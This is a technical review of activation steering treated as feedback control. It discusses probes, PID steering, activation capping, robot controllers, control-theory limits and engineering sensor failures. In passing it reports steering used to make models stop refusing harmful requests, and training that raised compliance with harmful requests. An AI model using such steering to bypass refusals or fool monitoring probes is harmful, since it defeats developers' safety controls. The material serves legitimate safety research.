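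A controller that checks its own steering direction may miss these successful restarts, which a judge of the text would see. The software adds the same steering vector at every token, so the reading at the steered layer may remain high after the text has returned to the original subject.

The 3.8% rate of successful restarts in Llama 3.3 70B probably isn't a good estimate for safety steering. The experiment only steered the model away from the user's question, not towards honesty or away from harm. The judge also counted only explicit restarts, so it would have missed an answer that drifted back to the topic without comment. The rate also depends on the prompt, and rose to 14.8% when the model was instructed to stop and get back on track after going off topic. Such an instruction could protect against hostile steering, but it could also weaken steering that a developer wants.

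### Models that report steering

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report edits to their activations. Each edit added a vector for a concept, such as London, at the last token of a prompt, and the model had to say whether an edit had taken place and which concept it represented. On 121 concepts that were not in the training data, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, reported 95.5% of the edits and named the right concept in 71.2%. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, reported 43.3%. No model reported an edit when there was none. Before this training, no model reported more than 8.1% of the edits.

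The model had in effect learned a directional probe rather than a general alarm for unusual activations, and it had the same weakness on unfamiliar directions as any other probe. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested Gemma 2 9B on new steering vectors of equal length, built by other methods. The model reported 64–96% of the edits when a vector had a cosine of about 0.7 or more with the type used in training, but at most 9% when the cosine was below 0.3.

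Models trained to report steering became easier to steer. On 150 factual questions, the researchers steered five models towards a particular wrong answer. After the training, the share of answers that followed the steering rose in all five, by 4 to 25 percentage points. In Gemma 2 9B, it rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. Part of the reason is that strong steering often made the original models incoherent, which counted as a failure to give the chosen wrong answer, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave that answer.

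The training also did general damage. Even without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after the training, up from 1% before. Gemma 2 9B's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. These side effects make it hard to tell whether the ability to report steering itself affects how easily a model can be steered.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa traced how Gemma 2 9B produces its reports. Vectors for different concepts start in different directions, but the changes they cause in later layers gradually turn towards a shared direction. The average cosine rises from about 0.2 at the steered layer to 0.75 at the last. A similar transformation exists in the original model but does not lead to a report.

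Steering a model at one layer also changes the activations at later layers. A developer might place a second probe at a later layer to get a reading that the steering hasn't directly changed, but that probe may also respond to the steering itself rather than to a change in behaviour. The developer can test for this by steering with unrelated vectors of the same length. If the second probe's reading rises while the outcome measure stays the same, the probe is responding to the steering.

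## Feedback controllers that run on model activations

Steering can move a controller's reading to its target without changing the model's behaviour, so the source of the reading matters. Some recent controllers read a direction in the activations, and others measure a robot's movements. One controller, based on a design from industrial control, takes no readings while the model is answering.

### Proportional, integral and derivative control

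A PID controller adds three terms based on the error, which is the target minus the reading. With gains P, I and D, its action at step k is:

uₖ = P·eₖ + I·(sum of earlier errors) + D·(eₖ − eₖ₋₁)

Suppose the target is 10 and the last three readings were 4, 6 and 7, so the errors were 6, 4 and 3. With P = 0.5, I = 0.1 and D = 0.2, the terms are:

- Proportional: 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, a response to the current error.
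- Integral: 0.1 × (6 + 4) = 1.0, a response to errors that have persisted.
- Derivative: 0.2 × (3 − 4) = −0.2, a reduction because the error is already falling.

The controller therefore applies an action of 2.3.

Proportional control alone can leave a lasting error. Suppose a disturbance adds 1 to the error at every step, and the controller removes half of the current error. The error settles at 2, where the controller removes 1 and the disturbance adds 1. An integral term, which sums past errors, keeps growing while the error is positive, until it offsets the disturbance by itself and the error reaches zero. The sum can also carry the system past its target, which is called overshoot. A derivative term reduces overshoot by weakening the correction as the error falls.

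### PID Steering

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) applies this design to language models by treating layers as steps in time. The error at each layer is the difference between the average activations for two sets of prompts, such as toxic and non-toxic ones. Ordinary steering with this difference-of-means vector is proportional control. PID Steering adds the sum of the errors at all earlier layers and the change in error since the previous layer.

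The error therefore accumulates over layers, not tokens. In the version used against toxicity, the researchers compute the gaps one layer at a time with steering already active at the earlier layers, so each gap includes the effect of that steering. This feedback takes place on the training prompts. Afterwards, the software adds the same vector at a given layer in every conversation, whatever the activations are. This is open-loop control by the definition used earlier, although the researchers used a closed loop to design the vectors.

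The stability analysis approximates each layer by a linear map A. The gap e then changes from one layer to the next as follows:

eₖ₊₁ = Aₖ(eₖ − uₖ) + wₖ

The disturbance w combines the layer's nonlinear effects with the differences between individual prompts. The analysis assumes that w stays bounded and that no layer multiplies the gap by more than M. Proportional control then keeps the gap bounded if M·|1 − P| is below 1. If M is 2, for example, this condition holds when P is between 0.5 and 1.5.

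For proportional and integral control together, Nguyen and colleagues give the condition q + M·I < 1, where q is the largest factor by which a layer can stretch the gap after the proportional correction. The proof contains a sign error, and the condition is not sufficient in general. Suppose every layer halves the gap and reverses its sign, so that A = −0.5, and let P = 1, I = 0.1 and w = 0. Then q + M·I is only 0.05, but each new gap equals 0.05 times the sum of the earlier ones. Both the gap and the sum eventually grow by about 5% per layer. The condition is sufficient if A is the same positive number at every layer, but real layers are matrices that differ from each other. The proof for the full PID version relies on the same result.

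A corrected theorem would still cover only the average gap on the training prompts, not the activations in a particular conversation or the toxicity of the text. It also describes what happens as the number of layers grows, but most models have a few dozen layers, which may be too few for the gap to settle. In a test on a random network with 150 layers, proportional control left a lasting gap. Integral control removed the gap after a large overshoot, and the derivative term reduced the overshoot.

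The toxicity results come from ratings of the generated text, so they do not depend on the gap. The table compares PID Steering with proportional steering, also computed layer by layer. The last column gives scores on a test of general knowledge.

| Model | Steering | Toxic, by classifier | Toxic, by a 72B model | Knowledge score |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 4.17% | 14.17% | 53.1 |
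| Gemma 2 2B | Proportional | 0.68% | 3.70% | 51.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | PID | 0.51% | 3.40% | 51.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 5.80% | 15.81% | 65.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Proportional | 1.21% | 5.73% | 64.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | PID | 0.72% | 4.90% | 64.5 |

Proportional steering accounts for most of the reduction. The further gain from PID is about as large as the run-to-run variation in the classifier's scores, but clearly larger than the run-to-run variation in the 72B model's ratings. In a separate test, which steered models to stop refusing harmful requests, PID raised the success rate by 0.3 to 5.8 percentage points over difference-of-means steering in seven models. In an eighth model, which had extra training to keep refusing, it raised the rate from 12% to 35%.

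### Integral action with a biased sensor

Even a correct proof of stability says nothing about whether the sensor is accurate. Let x be the true state and r the target, and suppose the sensor always reads too high by a constant b:

y = x + b

The controller sees the error r − y. Its integral term keeps changing the action as long as this error differs from zero, so the system can come to rest only when:

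r − (x + b) = 0, which means x = r − b

If a sensor has a constant bias b, the controller brings the reading exactly to its target but leaves the true state off by b. Suppose a heating controller has a target of 20 degrees, a thermometer that reads 2 degrees too high, and a room at 10 degrees. If each step raises the temperature by half the gap between the target and the reading, the room goes to 14, 16, 17 and 17.5 degrees and settles at 18, while the thermometer settles at 20. Better gains would only get the room to 18 degrees faster. The bias doesn't affect stability, because it acts like a change of target.

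A probe that scores French text 2 units too high would have the same effect. The controller would hold every answer at the target score, so the French answers would fall 2 units short of the intended behaviour. Steering can also cause the bias, because it may raise the probe's score more than it raises the behaviour being measured. In PID Steering, the error can come from the target. If the two sets of training prompts differ in topic as well as toxicity, closing the gap between them changes both.

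### Activation capping as a limiter

Activation capping does not use past errors and acts only when a token's score on the Assistant Axis is below the cap. To find the axis, Lu and colleagues asked the models 240 questions under each role's five prompts, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another language model checked the answers, and only those fully in role counted towards the role average.

They set the cap using scores from 912,000 sampled answers, which included both default and role-play answers. Of the percentiles they tried (1st, 25th, 50th and 75th), the 25th gave the best balance between reducing harmful answers and preserving ability. "Normal activity" therefore means a mixture of the default assistant and hundreds of invented characters, rather than a sample of ordinary conversations.

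Anthropic's research summary describes capping as a light-touch method that leaves most behaviour alone. But if token scores are spread evenly around the default average, which is close to the cap, capping changes about half the tokens in ordinary answers, though many of these changes would be small. Each push makes up the whole shortfall, so its size has no upper limit.

A score on the axis predicts harm only moderately well. In one test, Lu and colleagues gave the model a role in the first turn of a conversation and made a harmful request in the second. The absolute correlation between the first turn's score and the rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52, so the score accounted for roughly 15–27% of the variation. In longer conversations, the user's latest message predicted the model's position on the axis well but predicted the change from the previous turn poorly. This suggests that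 the position depends more on the current message than on gradual build-up, so a controller without memory loses little here.

The main results use outcome measures that do not depend on the axis. For harm, a language model judged the tested models' answers to 1,100 prompts that assigned them a harmful character. Without capping, 65–89% of the answers were harmful, depending on the model. The best capping settings cut this rate by nearly 60% according to the paper, and by roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary. A 60% cut would leave 26–35% of the answers harmful, compared with at most 4.5% when the same questions were asked without an assigned character.

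Lu and colleagues measured ability with tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. Capping caused no overall loss and slightly improved individual scores at some settings. The emotional intelligence test is useful because pushing a model towards a professional manner might make it colder, but the test had only 171 questions.

They also replayed several conversations that had gone wrong. In one, the unsteered Llama model endorsed a simulated user's suicidal thoughts, while the capped model recognised them as signs of serious distress. The user's messages were the same in both versions, so the simulated user could not react to the better answers. The researchers report that scores on the axis also stayed in the default range during such a replay. The formula guarantees this at the capped layers, but they say the case-study scores came from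 a middle layer before those. Capping can affect that layer only through the text the model writes, so the scores are some evidence that the text changed, although they are not independent of the axis.

### Robots with a sensor outside the model

A robot controller can measure the behaviour directly. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* uses a PID controller to try to make a simulated robot arm move higher or faster while it completes its task. The controller reads the arm's measured height or speed, so changing the model's neurons affects the reading only if the arm moves differently.

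The controller turns the error into a single strength between 0 and 20 and sets ten neurons to that value. The researchers chose neurons that promote words such as "up" and "forward". A second controller, trained by reinforcement learning, sets each neuron separately. It takes as input the neurons' activations, their latest changes, its own previous settings and the time elapsed. Its training reward combines height or speed with success at the task.

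The table shows averages over four groups of simulated tasks for OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Strength | Success, height steering | Height (m) | Success, speed steering | Speed (cm/s) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No steering | 71.4% | 0.792 | 71.4% | 14.2 |
| Fixed at 5 | 70.8% | 0.791 | 71.6% | 14.4 |
| Fixed at 10 | 71.3% | 0.790 | 57.9% | 14.1 |
| Fixed at 20 | 27.4% | 0.756 | 1.9% | 12.3 |
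| PID | 71.0% | 0.791 | 72.5% | 14.3 |
| Learned | 73.9% | 0.787 | 76.1% | 14.2 |

Closed-loop control avoids the collapse seen at a fixed strength of 20, as the researchers emphasise, but a fixed strength of 5 also avoids it. None of the methods raised the arm's average height or noticeably raised its average speed. These averages include periods when the arm has to stay low or still, which have less effect on a measure of how long and how far the arm stayed above a set height. Under the two closed-loop controllers, that measure changed by at most 8% in either direction, with large variation between trials. In these tests, the controllers preserved success mainly because they changed the movement very little.

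Feedback did better on a different set of pick-and-place tasks. The PID controller raised the average speed from 16.9 to 18.9 cm/s and success from 40% to 46%. The learned controller raised them to 21.4 cm/s and 49%. A fixed strength of 20 gave the highest speed, 25.2 cm/s, but only 15% success. The learned controller's higher success may come partly from its training, which rewarded success on each task separately.

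### SteerAct

*SteerAct* (Zhou, Li et al., 2026) steers robots with one SAE feature and uses that feature's history to decide when to act. For each task, it selects the feature whose activity over time differs most between the successful and failed attempts in a set of 24.

The method describes this activity by the order of its values. Readings of 2, 5 and 3, for example, form the pattern lowest, highest, middle. Three readings can be ordered in six ways, and the method counts how often each order occurs. A constant bias in the readings does not affect the counts, since 12, 15 and 13 have the same order as 2, 5 and 3. A bias that changes during the task could still distort the counts.

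Steering starts only if two gates are open. The support gate opens when the history is long enough and similar enough to the stored attempts to compare meaningfully with them. The failure gate opens when the history is closer to the failed attempts than to the successful ones. The software then tries a bounded range of positive and negative strengths and picks the one that should make the feature's history most like that of a successful attempt. The history contains readings taken before each edit, so an edit does not raise its own reading.

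On two sets of nine simulated tasks with 200 attempts each, SteerAct raised the average task completion rate of a model called π0.5 from 69.0% to 77.7% and from 62.3% to 71.9%. For a second model, Fast-WAM, the rate rose from 69.3% to 78.6% and from 23.3% to 26.8%. On real robots that folded cloth, moved a ping-pong ball and pushed a cube, π0.5 completed the task in 31.1% of attempts without steering and 52.2% with it. With 90 attempts per method, this gain is statistically significant, but SteerAct's lead over the best competing method, which reached 40.0%, is not.

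Zhou and colleagues also removed the gates on eight further simulated tasks:

| Steering | Average success |
|---|---:|
| None | 23.6% |
| No gates | 22.4% |
| Failure gate only | 23.1% |
| Support gate only | 29.9% |
| Both gates | 36.1% |
| Start after 10 steps | 24.6% |
| Start after 20 steps | 24.9% |

Steering without the gates did not help, which is stronger evidence for gating than most of the language-model studies offer. Random skipping at the same rate would be a stricter comparison than a fixed delay. Most of the 8.7-point gain did not require an adjustable strength, since π0.5 reached 75.8% on the first set of nine tasks with both gates and a fixed strength.

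Success also depended on the edit's location. On the real robots, steering in the part of the model that generates actions, instead of the part that encodes inputs, had a success rate of only 33.3%.

### A policy that picks a feature at each token

*Control Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) trains a small network to choose which SAE feature to amplify at each token. The network reads the full activation at one layer of Gemma 2 2B and adds the chosen feature's direction at a preset strength. It can choose only from an initial set of features and those that have already been active in the same answer. It has no target reading. Training rewards the network for a correct answer, or for a refusal in the tests with harmful requests, but the network receives no such feedback in use.

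A controller rewarded for correct answers can also learn to fix the format of the model's answers. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, the controller raised accuracy from 52.1% to 55.4%. Restricting the model's output to the letters A to D raised accuracy from 51.5% to 55.2%, and the controller added only 0.36 points on top of this restriction. Most of the controller's gain on this test therefore seems to come from giving valid answers rather than from better knowledge.

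On harmful requests, steering raised the safety score from 41.5% to 49.1%. The unsteered score had a standard deviation of 9 points across three runs, and always amplifying the most active feature reached 48.0%, so the benefit of a learned choice of feature is unclear. Rewarding the controller for refusing harmful requests also doesn't train it to answer harmless ones. On a separate test for needless refusals, the score rose from 86.4% to 87.6%, but that test used a controller at another layer, so the first controller may still cause needless refusals.

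The method logs the feature chosen at each token, but a feature's label is a poor guide to its effect. Cho and colleagues found that a feature labelled "emotional relationships" helped with speed calculations, and that one for mathematical notation failed on some arithmetic.

### Sensors, limits and outcomes compared

| Controller | Reads at run time | Action | Limit on the action | Outcome measure |
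|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID Steering | Nothing in the additive version | Adds a fixed vector at each layer | Gains and vectors set in advance | Ratings of toxicity or harm |
| Activation capping | Score on the Assistant Axis | Raises low scores | Stops at the cap, with no limit on the size of a push | Ratings of harm, four ability tests |
| Robot PID | Measured height or speed | Sets ten neurons to one value | Strength from 0 to 20 | Task success, movement |
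| Learned robot controller | Neuron activations, past settings, time | Sets ten neurons separately | Training penalises lost task success | Task success, movement |
| SteerAct | History of one feature | Adds that feature's direction | Two gates and a bounded strength | Task success |
| Control Reinforcement Learning | Full activation at one layer | Adds one feature's direction per token | One feature at a preset strength | Correct answers or refusals |

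The limits differ in how they protect against a faulty sensor. If an error in the axis lowered every score by 50 units, activation capping would add up to 50 extra units at each token and each capped layer. A robot PID controller with a stuck speed sensor could not exceed a strength of 20, but a constant strength of 20 cut task success to 2%. A limit on the controller's action protects the system only if the model still works when the controller stays at that limit.

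## What control theory says about acting on imperfect measurements

In engineering, controller designs such as PID come with proofs, but each proof depends on assumptions about the system and its sensors. Control theory describes a system by its state, a set of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines what the system does next. For a cart on a track, the state is its position and velocity. Controllers rarely measure the whole state exactly, so much of the theory deals with partial or noisy measurements.

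### Observability

A system is observable if its readings over time, together with the known inputs, are enough to work out its state. Suppose a cart has position p and constant velocity v:

p_next = p + v, v_next = v

The state of an object moving at constant velocity consists of its position p and its velocity v, measured in distance per time step. A position sensor reads p now and p + v one step later. Subtracting the first reading from the second gives v, so the whole state is observable. A speedometer reads v both times, which fits any position, and more readings from it cannot narrow the position down.

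Linear systems have a general test. Suppose the state x has n coordinates and changes to Ax at each step, and the sensor reads Cx. The sensor passes if C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ together contain n linearly independent rows. The position sensor passes because its rows, (1, 0) and (1, 1), are independent. The speedometer fails because both of its rows are (0, 1).

A developer can record all of a language model's activations, so they aren't hidden like the cart's position, but a linear probe discards most of the information in them. An activation with 4,096 coordinates can change along 4,095 independent directions without changing the probe's score. A controller might infer some of these changes from later readings, but only if it has a model of how activations develop. The controller also doesn't need full observability. It needs only decision sufficiency, which means enough information to choose the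 best action.

*Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (2024) applies the concept of observability to users, who see only the text. It found that language models are generally observable without a system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions) but not with one. In GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, different internal trajectories could produce the same text. A judge who reads only the answer can therefore assess what the model did, but can't always determine the internal state that produced it.

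*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a narrower concept for robots, which is whether a function can recover one attribute of the robot's behaviour, such as the type of grasp, from the activation at one layer. A probe can meet this criterion without recovering the rest of the state. The paper defines controllability separately.

### State estimation and the separation principle

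If a system is observable but its sensor is noisy, a controller can estimate the state. The Kalman filter first predicts the state from a model of the system and then corrects the prediction with the new reading:

estimate = prediction + K · (reading − prediction), where K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance of the prediction's error, and R is the variance of the sensor's noise. Suppose the filter predicts that a cart is at 10 metres, with P = 3, and the sensor reads 14 metres, with R = 1. Then K is 0.75 and the estimate is 13 metres. The variance of the estimate is (1 − K)P = 0.75, which is lower than either P or R. If the sensor were noisier, with R = 9, K would be 0.25 and the estimate would be 11 metres.

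The filter gives the lowest average squared error if the model is linear and correct, and the noise is Gaussian with known variance and independent from one step to the next. If readings share an error, the estimate can be wrong by much more than the standard deviation the filter calculates. Suppose the cart stands still and the sensor always reads 2 metres too high. After 100 readings with R = 1, the filter calculates a standard deviation of about 0.1 metres, but its estimate is still almost 2 metres too high.

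A probe's errors are probably often shared across the tokens of one answer too, and averaging over those tokens does not remove a shared error.

According to the separation principle, an engineer can design the best estimator and the best controller separately, and the combination will still be optimal. This requires a correct linear model, known Gaussian noise, and a cost based on the squares of the state and the action. Dean and Recht (2020), in *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, give the equations for a simple estimator that show why the two designs don't interfere. For a state with one coordinate, let the system follow x_next = ax + bu, and let the controller apply u = −k · estimate. If e is the estimate minus the true state, then:

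x_next = (a − bk)x − bk·e

e_next = (a − L)e + L · noise

L is the weight the estimator gives to each correction. The controller's setting k does not appear in the second equation, so it does not affect the estimate's accuracy. With a = 1.2, b = 1, k = 0.7 and L = 0.9, the error shrinks to 0.3 times its previous size at each step, before new noise is added.

Now suppose that a is really 1.3, while the estimator still uses 1.2. The second equation becomes:

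e_next = 0.3e − 0.1x + 0.9 · noise

The error now depends on the state, and the state depends on the controller, so the engineer can no longer design the estimator and the controller separately. Steering creates a similar dependence when it raises a probe's score more than it changes the behaviour. Developers usually train a probe on unsteered text and choose the steering strength afterwards, but the separation principle does not justify this for a language model because the model is nonlinear.

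### Doyle's counterexample

An optimal controller for a linear system tolerates large errors in its model if it measures the whole state exactly. It remains stable even if its actuator has little more than half the assumed strength. In 1978, the engineer John Doyle showed that this guarantee no longer holds when a Kalman filter estimates the state, so an optimal controller can be fragile even in a linear system.

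His example is a system with two state variables that matches the designer's model in every respect except the strength of the actuator, which is m times the assumed value. The loop can be stable only if both of these conditions hold:

1 + (1 − m)df > 0

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

The number d increases with the size of the disturbances the designer expects, and f increases with the penalty on deviations from the target. If both are 10, the system becomes unstable when the actuator is more than 1% stronger or more than 8% weaker than assumed. If both are 100, it becomes unstable when the actuator is just over 0.01% stronger than assumed. The filter uses the assumed strength to predict the effect of each action, so an error in that value also distorts the estimate used to choose the next action.

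Doyle concluded that engineers have to test the margins of each design, because optimality does not guarantee any margin. His example doesn't imply that most such controllers are fragile.

Developers do not know the effect of steering to within 1%. In Bajwa and Poesio's tests, for example, one direction produced strong sycophancy at strength 1 and incoherent text at strength 2. Doyle's example does not apply directly to the activation controllers described earlier, because they do not combine a Kalman filter with an optimal controller. But a developer can still test the margin by multiplying the chosen steering strength by 0.5 or 2 and checking the effect on the outcome measure.

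### Learned sensors and their training data

A camera is a closer comparison to a probe than a thermometer is, because software has to learn from examples how to interpret its images. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, studied a controller that learns to estimate a vehicle's position from images. This is the closest formal match to a probe in a control loop. The guarantee has these assumptions:

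- The vehicle's motion follows known linear equations.
- At the training points, the position error is at most R₀.
- At a distance D from the nearest training point, the error is larger by at most S·D, as long as D is no more than a radius r.

Let D₀ be the largest distance from the training data that the vehicle would reach with a perfect sensor. Let G be the largest distance that a sensor error of 1 can push the vehicle off its path. The sensor error E and the distance D then limit each other:

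E ≤ R₀ + S·D

D ≤ D₀ + G·E

Substituting the limit on D into the limit on E gives:

E ≤ (R₀ + S·D₀) / (1 − S·G)

The bound holds if S·G is below 1 and D stays within r. (Dean and colleagues print the bound without the S before D₀, but their two inequalities require it.) Suppose R₀ = 0.1, S = 0.5, D₀ = 0.2 and r = 1. With G = 1, the error is at most 0.4 and the distance at most 0.6, so the guarantee holds. With G = 1.8, the formula gives an error of up to 2 and a distance of up to 3.8. That distance is far outside the radius in which the assumption about S holds, so there is no guarantee.

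The sensor's accuracy and the vehicle's staying near the training data depend on each other. A controller that reacts strongly to errors can drive the vehicle away from that data and make the sensor less accurate, even if the perception software is unchanged. Dean and colleagues also show that the limit on S·G is strict for some systems. Once S·G reaches 1 in those systems, some pattern of errors within the assumed limits prevents the system from settling at its target.

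Simulations compared controllers designed with this condition to standard ones, including a Kalman filter combined with an optimal controller. The tasks were to move a blurry circle and drive a car using images from its dashboard camera. The standard controllers drifted away from the training data until perception and control both failed. The robust controllers stayed close to the training data, even with a type of perception software that may not always meet the assumption about S.

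Good average accuracy isn't enough for this guarantee. Dean and Recht construct a sensor that is correct everywhere within a range except at a single point. To put numbers on their example, suppose the state doubles at each step and the controller subtracts twice the reading. A correct reading of 3 brings the state from 3 to 0. But if the sensor reads 0 at exactly 3, the controller does nothing and the state becomes 6. If the sensor also reads 0 everywhere beyond 5, the state keeps doubling, to 12, 24 and so on. The sensor's average error within the range is still zero, because a single point has no weight in the average. AUROC is also an average, so a probe could have a high AUROC and still fail badly on a rare input.

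Guaranteeing a small error everywhere takes far more data. Dean and Recht's bound on the performance lost by using a learned sensor shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(p + 4)), where T is the number of training samples and p is the number of state coordinates the sensor has to recover. Halving the bound takes 2^(p + 4) times as much data, which is 64 times as much for a position on a map, where p is 2, and about a million times as much for 16 coordinates. The exponent does not depend on the number of pixels, so a language model's thousands of activation coordinates need not rule out such a guarantee. But the number of underlying quantities a probe would have to track is unknown.

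A developer can measure how far an activation is from the probe's training data, but also needs S and G to calculate the bound. In the earlier example, steering by 10 units raised the reading by 10 and the behaviour by 1. The error grew by 9 over a distance of 10, so S would be at least 0.9 and G would have to be below about 1.1. The equations of motion determine G for a vehicle, but there are no comparable equations for calculating it for a conversation. Limiting edits to the natural range serves the same purpose as keeping the vehicle near its training data, but it gives no guarantee without the bound.

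### Errors that compound

Imitation learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to copy an expert. A policy trained only on situations that the expert encountered may not know how to recover from its own mistakes. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that its extra cost can grow with the square of the number of steps. If the policy makes a mistake with probability ε in the expert's situations, and each of T steps costs between 0 and 1, the bound is:

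policy's cost ≤ expert's cost + T²ε

The policy can make its first mistake at any of T steps, and each mistake can affect up to T steps. Suppose ε is 0.1%, T is 100, and a single mistake makes all later steps wrong. The policy then makes about 4.9 wrong steps on average, which is within the bound of 10. If each mistake affected only one step, the average would be 0.1.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

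1. Train a policy on the expert's own runs.
2. Run that policy and record the situations it encounters.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of these situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

The extra cost can then be close to uTε, where ε is the error rate of the best available policy on the collected situations and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The extra cost grows linearly in T only if u stays small, meaning the expert can recover quickly from any mistake. The proof also requires enough rounds of training and a suitable training loss.

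For a steering controller, the equivalent would be retraining on steered activations, as described earlier. But DAgger needs an expert who knows the right action at each step. A developer can use an outcome measure to detect that an answer was harmful, but not to determine which steering strength at token 40 would have prevented it. Some mistakes also cannot be undone. A model can return to the subject after drifting off topic, but it cannot retract dangerous instructions once a user has read them.

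Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that ordinary imitation can achieve linear rather than quadratic growth in T without querying the expert further. This requires a deterministic expert that the policy can represent, the same policy parameters at every step, and training with logarithmic loss, which is also the usual loss for language models.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) showed that errors can even grow exponentially with T if actions can take any value in a range. This can happen with smooth, deterministic policies in systems where disturbances fade by themselves, though sufficiently varied training data can prevent it. Language models choose among discrete tokens, but steering strength is continuous, so it is unclear which of these results better applies to an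 activation controller.

### Why data from a running controller can mislead

Retraining on data from a running controller has a further difficulty, because the controller's actions depend on the readings. Let y be a reading for some unwanted behaviour and u the steering strength, and suppose the true relationship is:

y_next = 0.9y + 0.5u

If the controller always sets u = −y, the recorded data follow y_next = 0.4y. A developer who fits a model to these data could conclude that the reading falls to 0.4 of its value by itself and that steering has no effect. This model fits the data as well as the true one, y_next = 0.9y + 0.5u. *System Identification, Lecture 8* (Pelckmans, 2010) describes the general problem and two solutions. The first is to switch between controller settings. With u = −0.5y, the data follow y_next = 0.65y, and only the true coefficients fit the data from both settings.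 The second is to add an input that does not depend on the readings.

Noise can also reverse the apparent effect of an action. A controller responds to noise in its readings, so its actions correlate with earlier noise. Several methods that work well on open-loop data therefore give biased results under feedback (Enqvist, *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems, Lecture 10*). In the extreme case, the fitted model approaches the negative inverse of the controller (*Adaptive Control*, 2024). If the controller sets its action to u = −2y, where y is the reading, the fitted model may be y = −0.5u, whatever the action really does. The strongest downward pushes then seem to cause the highest readings, although the controller pushed hard because the readings were high.

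Good control makes estimation harder because it removes the variation that estimates depend on. *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification* (Abdalmoaty and Smith, 2024) quantifies this effect for linear systems. Where feedback reduces disturbances to a tenth of their size, the variance of standard estimates of the system's response is roughly 100 times as large as without that reduction.

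A developer can reduce these problems by randomly varying the steering in some conversations, independently of the readings. Randomly skipping interventions, as in the *VERS* test, also provides this variation. Common corrections may still leave some bias in nonlinear systems. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) fits the response to an independent input instead of the controller's actions, which reduces the bias from noise but removes it completely only for linear systems.

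### Where language models differ

A language model's weights specify exactly how each layer changes an activation, so developers know these dynamics better than most engineers know those of the systems they control. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, used the weights to approximate each layer as linear around the average activation for desirable prompts. Their controller uses these approximations to calculate how to spread the steering across layers while keeping both the edits and the deviations from the target small. They report better control of toxicity, truthfulness and refusal than with earlier steering methods.

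Their plan covers only one token's pass through the layers. It does not predict how the chosen token will affect later ones, although the controller runs again for each new token. In a conversation, the next activations also depend on which tokens are randomly sampled and how the user replies, so the weights alone do not provide equations of motion for the whole exchange.

There is also no agreed true state to compare the readings with. A car has a physical position, so an engineer can check a camera's estimate of it against another instrument. Skifstad and colleagues define the strength of a concept as the dot product of the activation with a direction. The reading always matches this definition, but it can still mismeasure toxicity or honesty. To assess those, developers rely on human or model judges, who may disagree. Without a trusted true value, a developer can't determine the noise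 variance for a Kalman filter, or R₀ and S for a learned sensor.

Unlike a car, a language model also takes each token it writes as new input. After making an error, it may continue or stop and start again, as Llama 3.3 70B sometimes did with off-topic answers. Its response to the same edit can therefore depend on the text so far, including any comment it has written about its own mistake.

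## Sensor failures in engineering and the safeguards that transfer

The guarantees of control theory hold only while sensors stay within assumed limits. Accident investigators have documented what happens when sensors exceed those limits, and some of the remedies engineers adopted could also work for controllers that act on activations.

### Three Mile Island: a light that showed the command

On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and a relief valve opened as intended. When the pressure fell, the valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the valve's indicator light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close, not that the valve had closed. The poorly trained operators did not recognise the leak,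 and a minor fault became a serious accident.

The plant had installed the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. A test of the light would have found nothing wrong, because the signal had been sent.

The lesson is to measure the outcome, not the command. In activation capping, a higher score after a push shows only that the software added the vector. An outcome measure, such as a judge that reads the finished text, is the equivalent of a sensor on the valve. It is slower than a probe and can also be wrong, but the edit doesn't set its value directly. Developers also need a record of the command. Xun first logged that an intervention had no effect, when the gate had never opened.

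### The 737 MAX: one sensor and repeated commands

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed shortly after take-off, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), traced both crashes to a flight-control function called MCAS, though it had only preliminary and interim reports on the second. MCAS measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, with one sensor. When this angle was high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down.

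A single MCAS command could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. If the pilots countered it with their electric trim switches, MCAS reset when they released the switches. Five seconds later, it issued another command if the sensor still read high. MCAS limited the size of each command but not their total. If each command moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees and the pilots reverse only 1.5 degrees of it, the stabiliser is 4 degrees out of position after four rounds, close to its physical limit of 4.2.

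The sensor on the Indonesian aircraft read about 21 degrees too high. The same fault had occurred on the previous flight, when the crew switched off the stabiliser's electric motor and landed safely. The FAA concluded from this that an average crew could handle the failure with existing procedures. It ordered airlines to use a revised procedure while Boeing worked on the software, and the second aircraft crashed four months later. One crew's success was weak evidence for the FAA's conclusion, especially as that crew had needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem.

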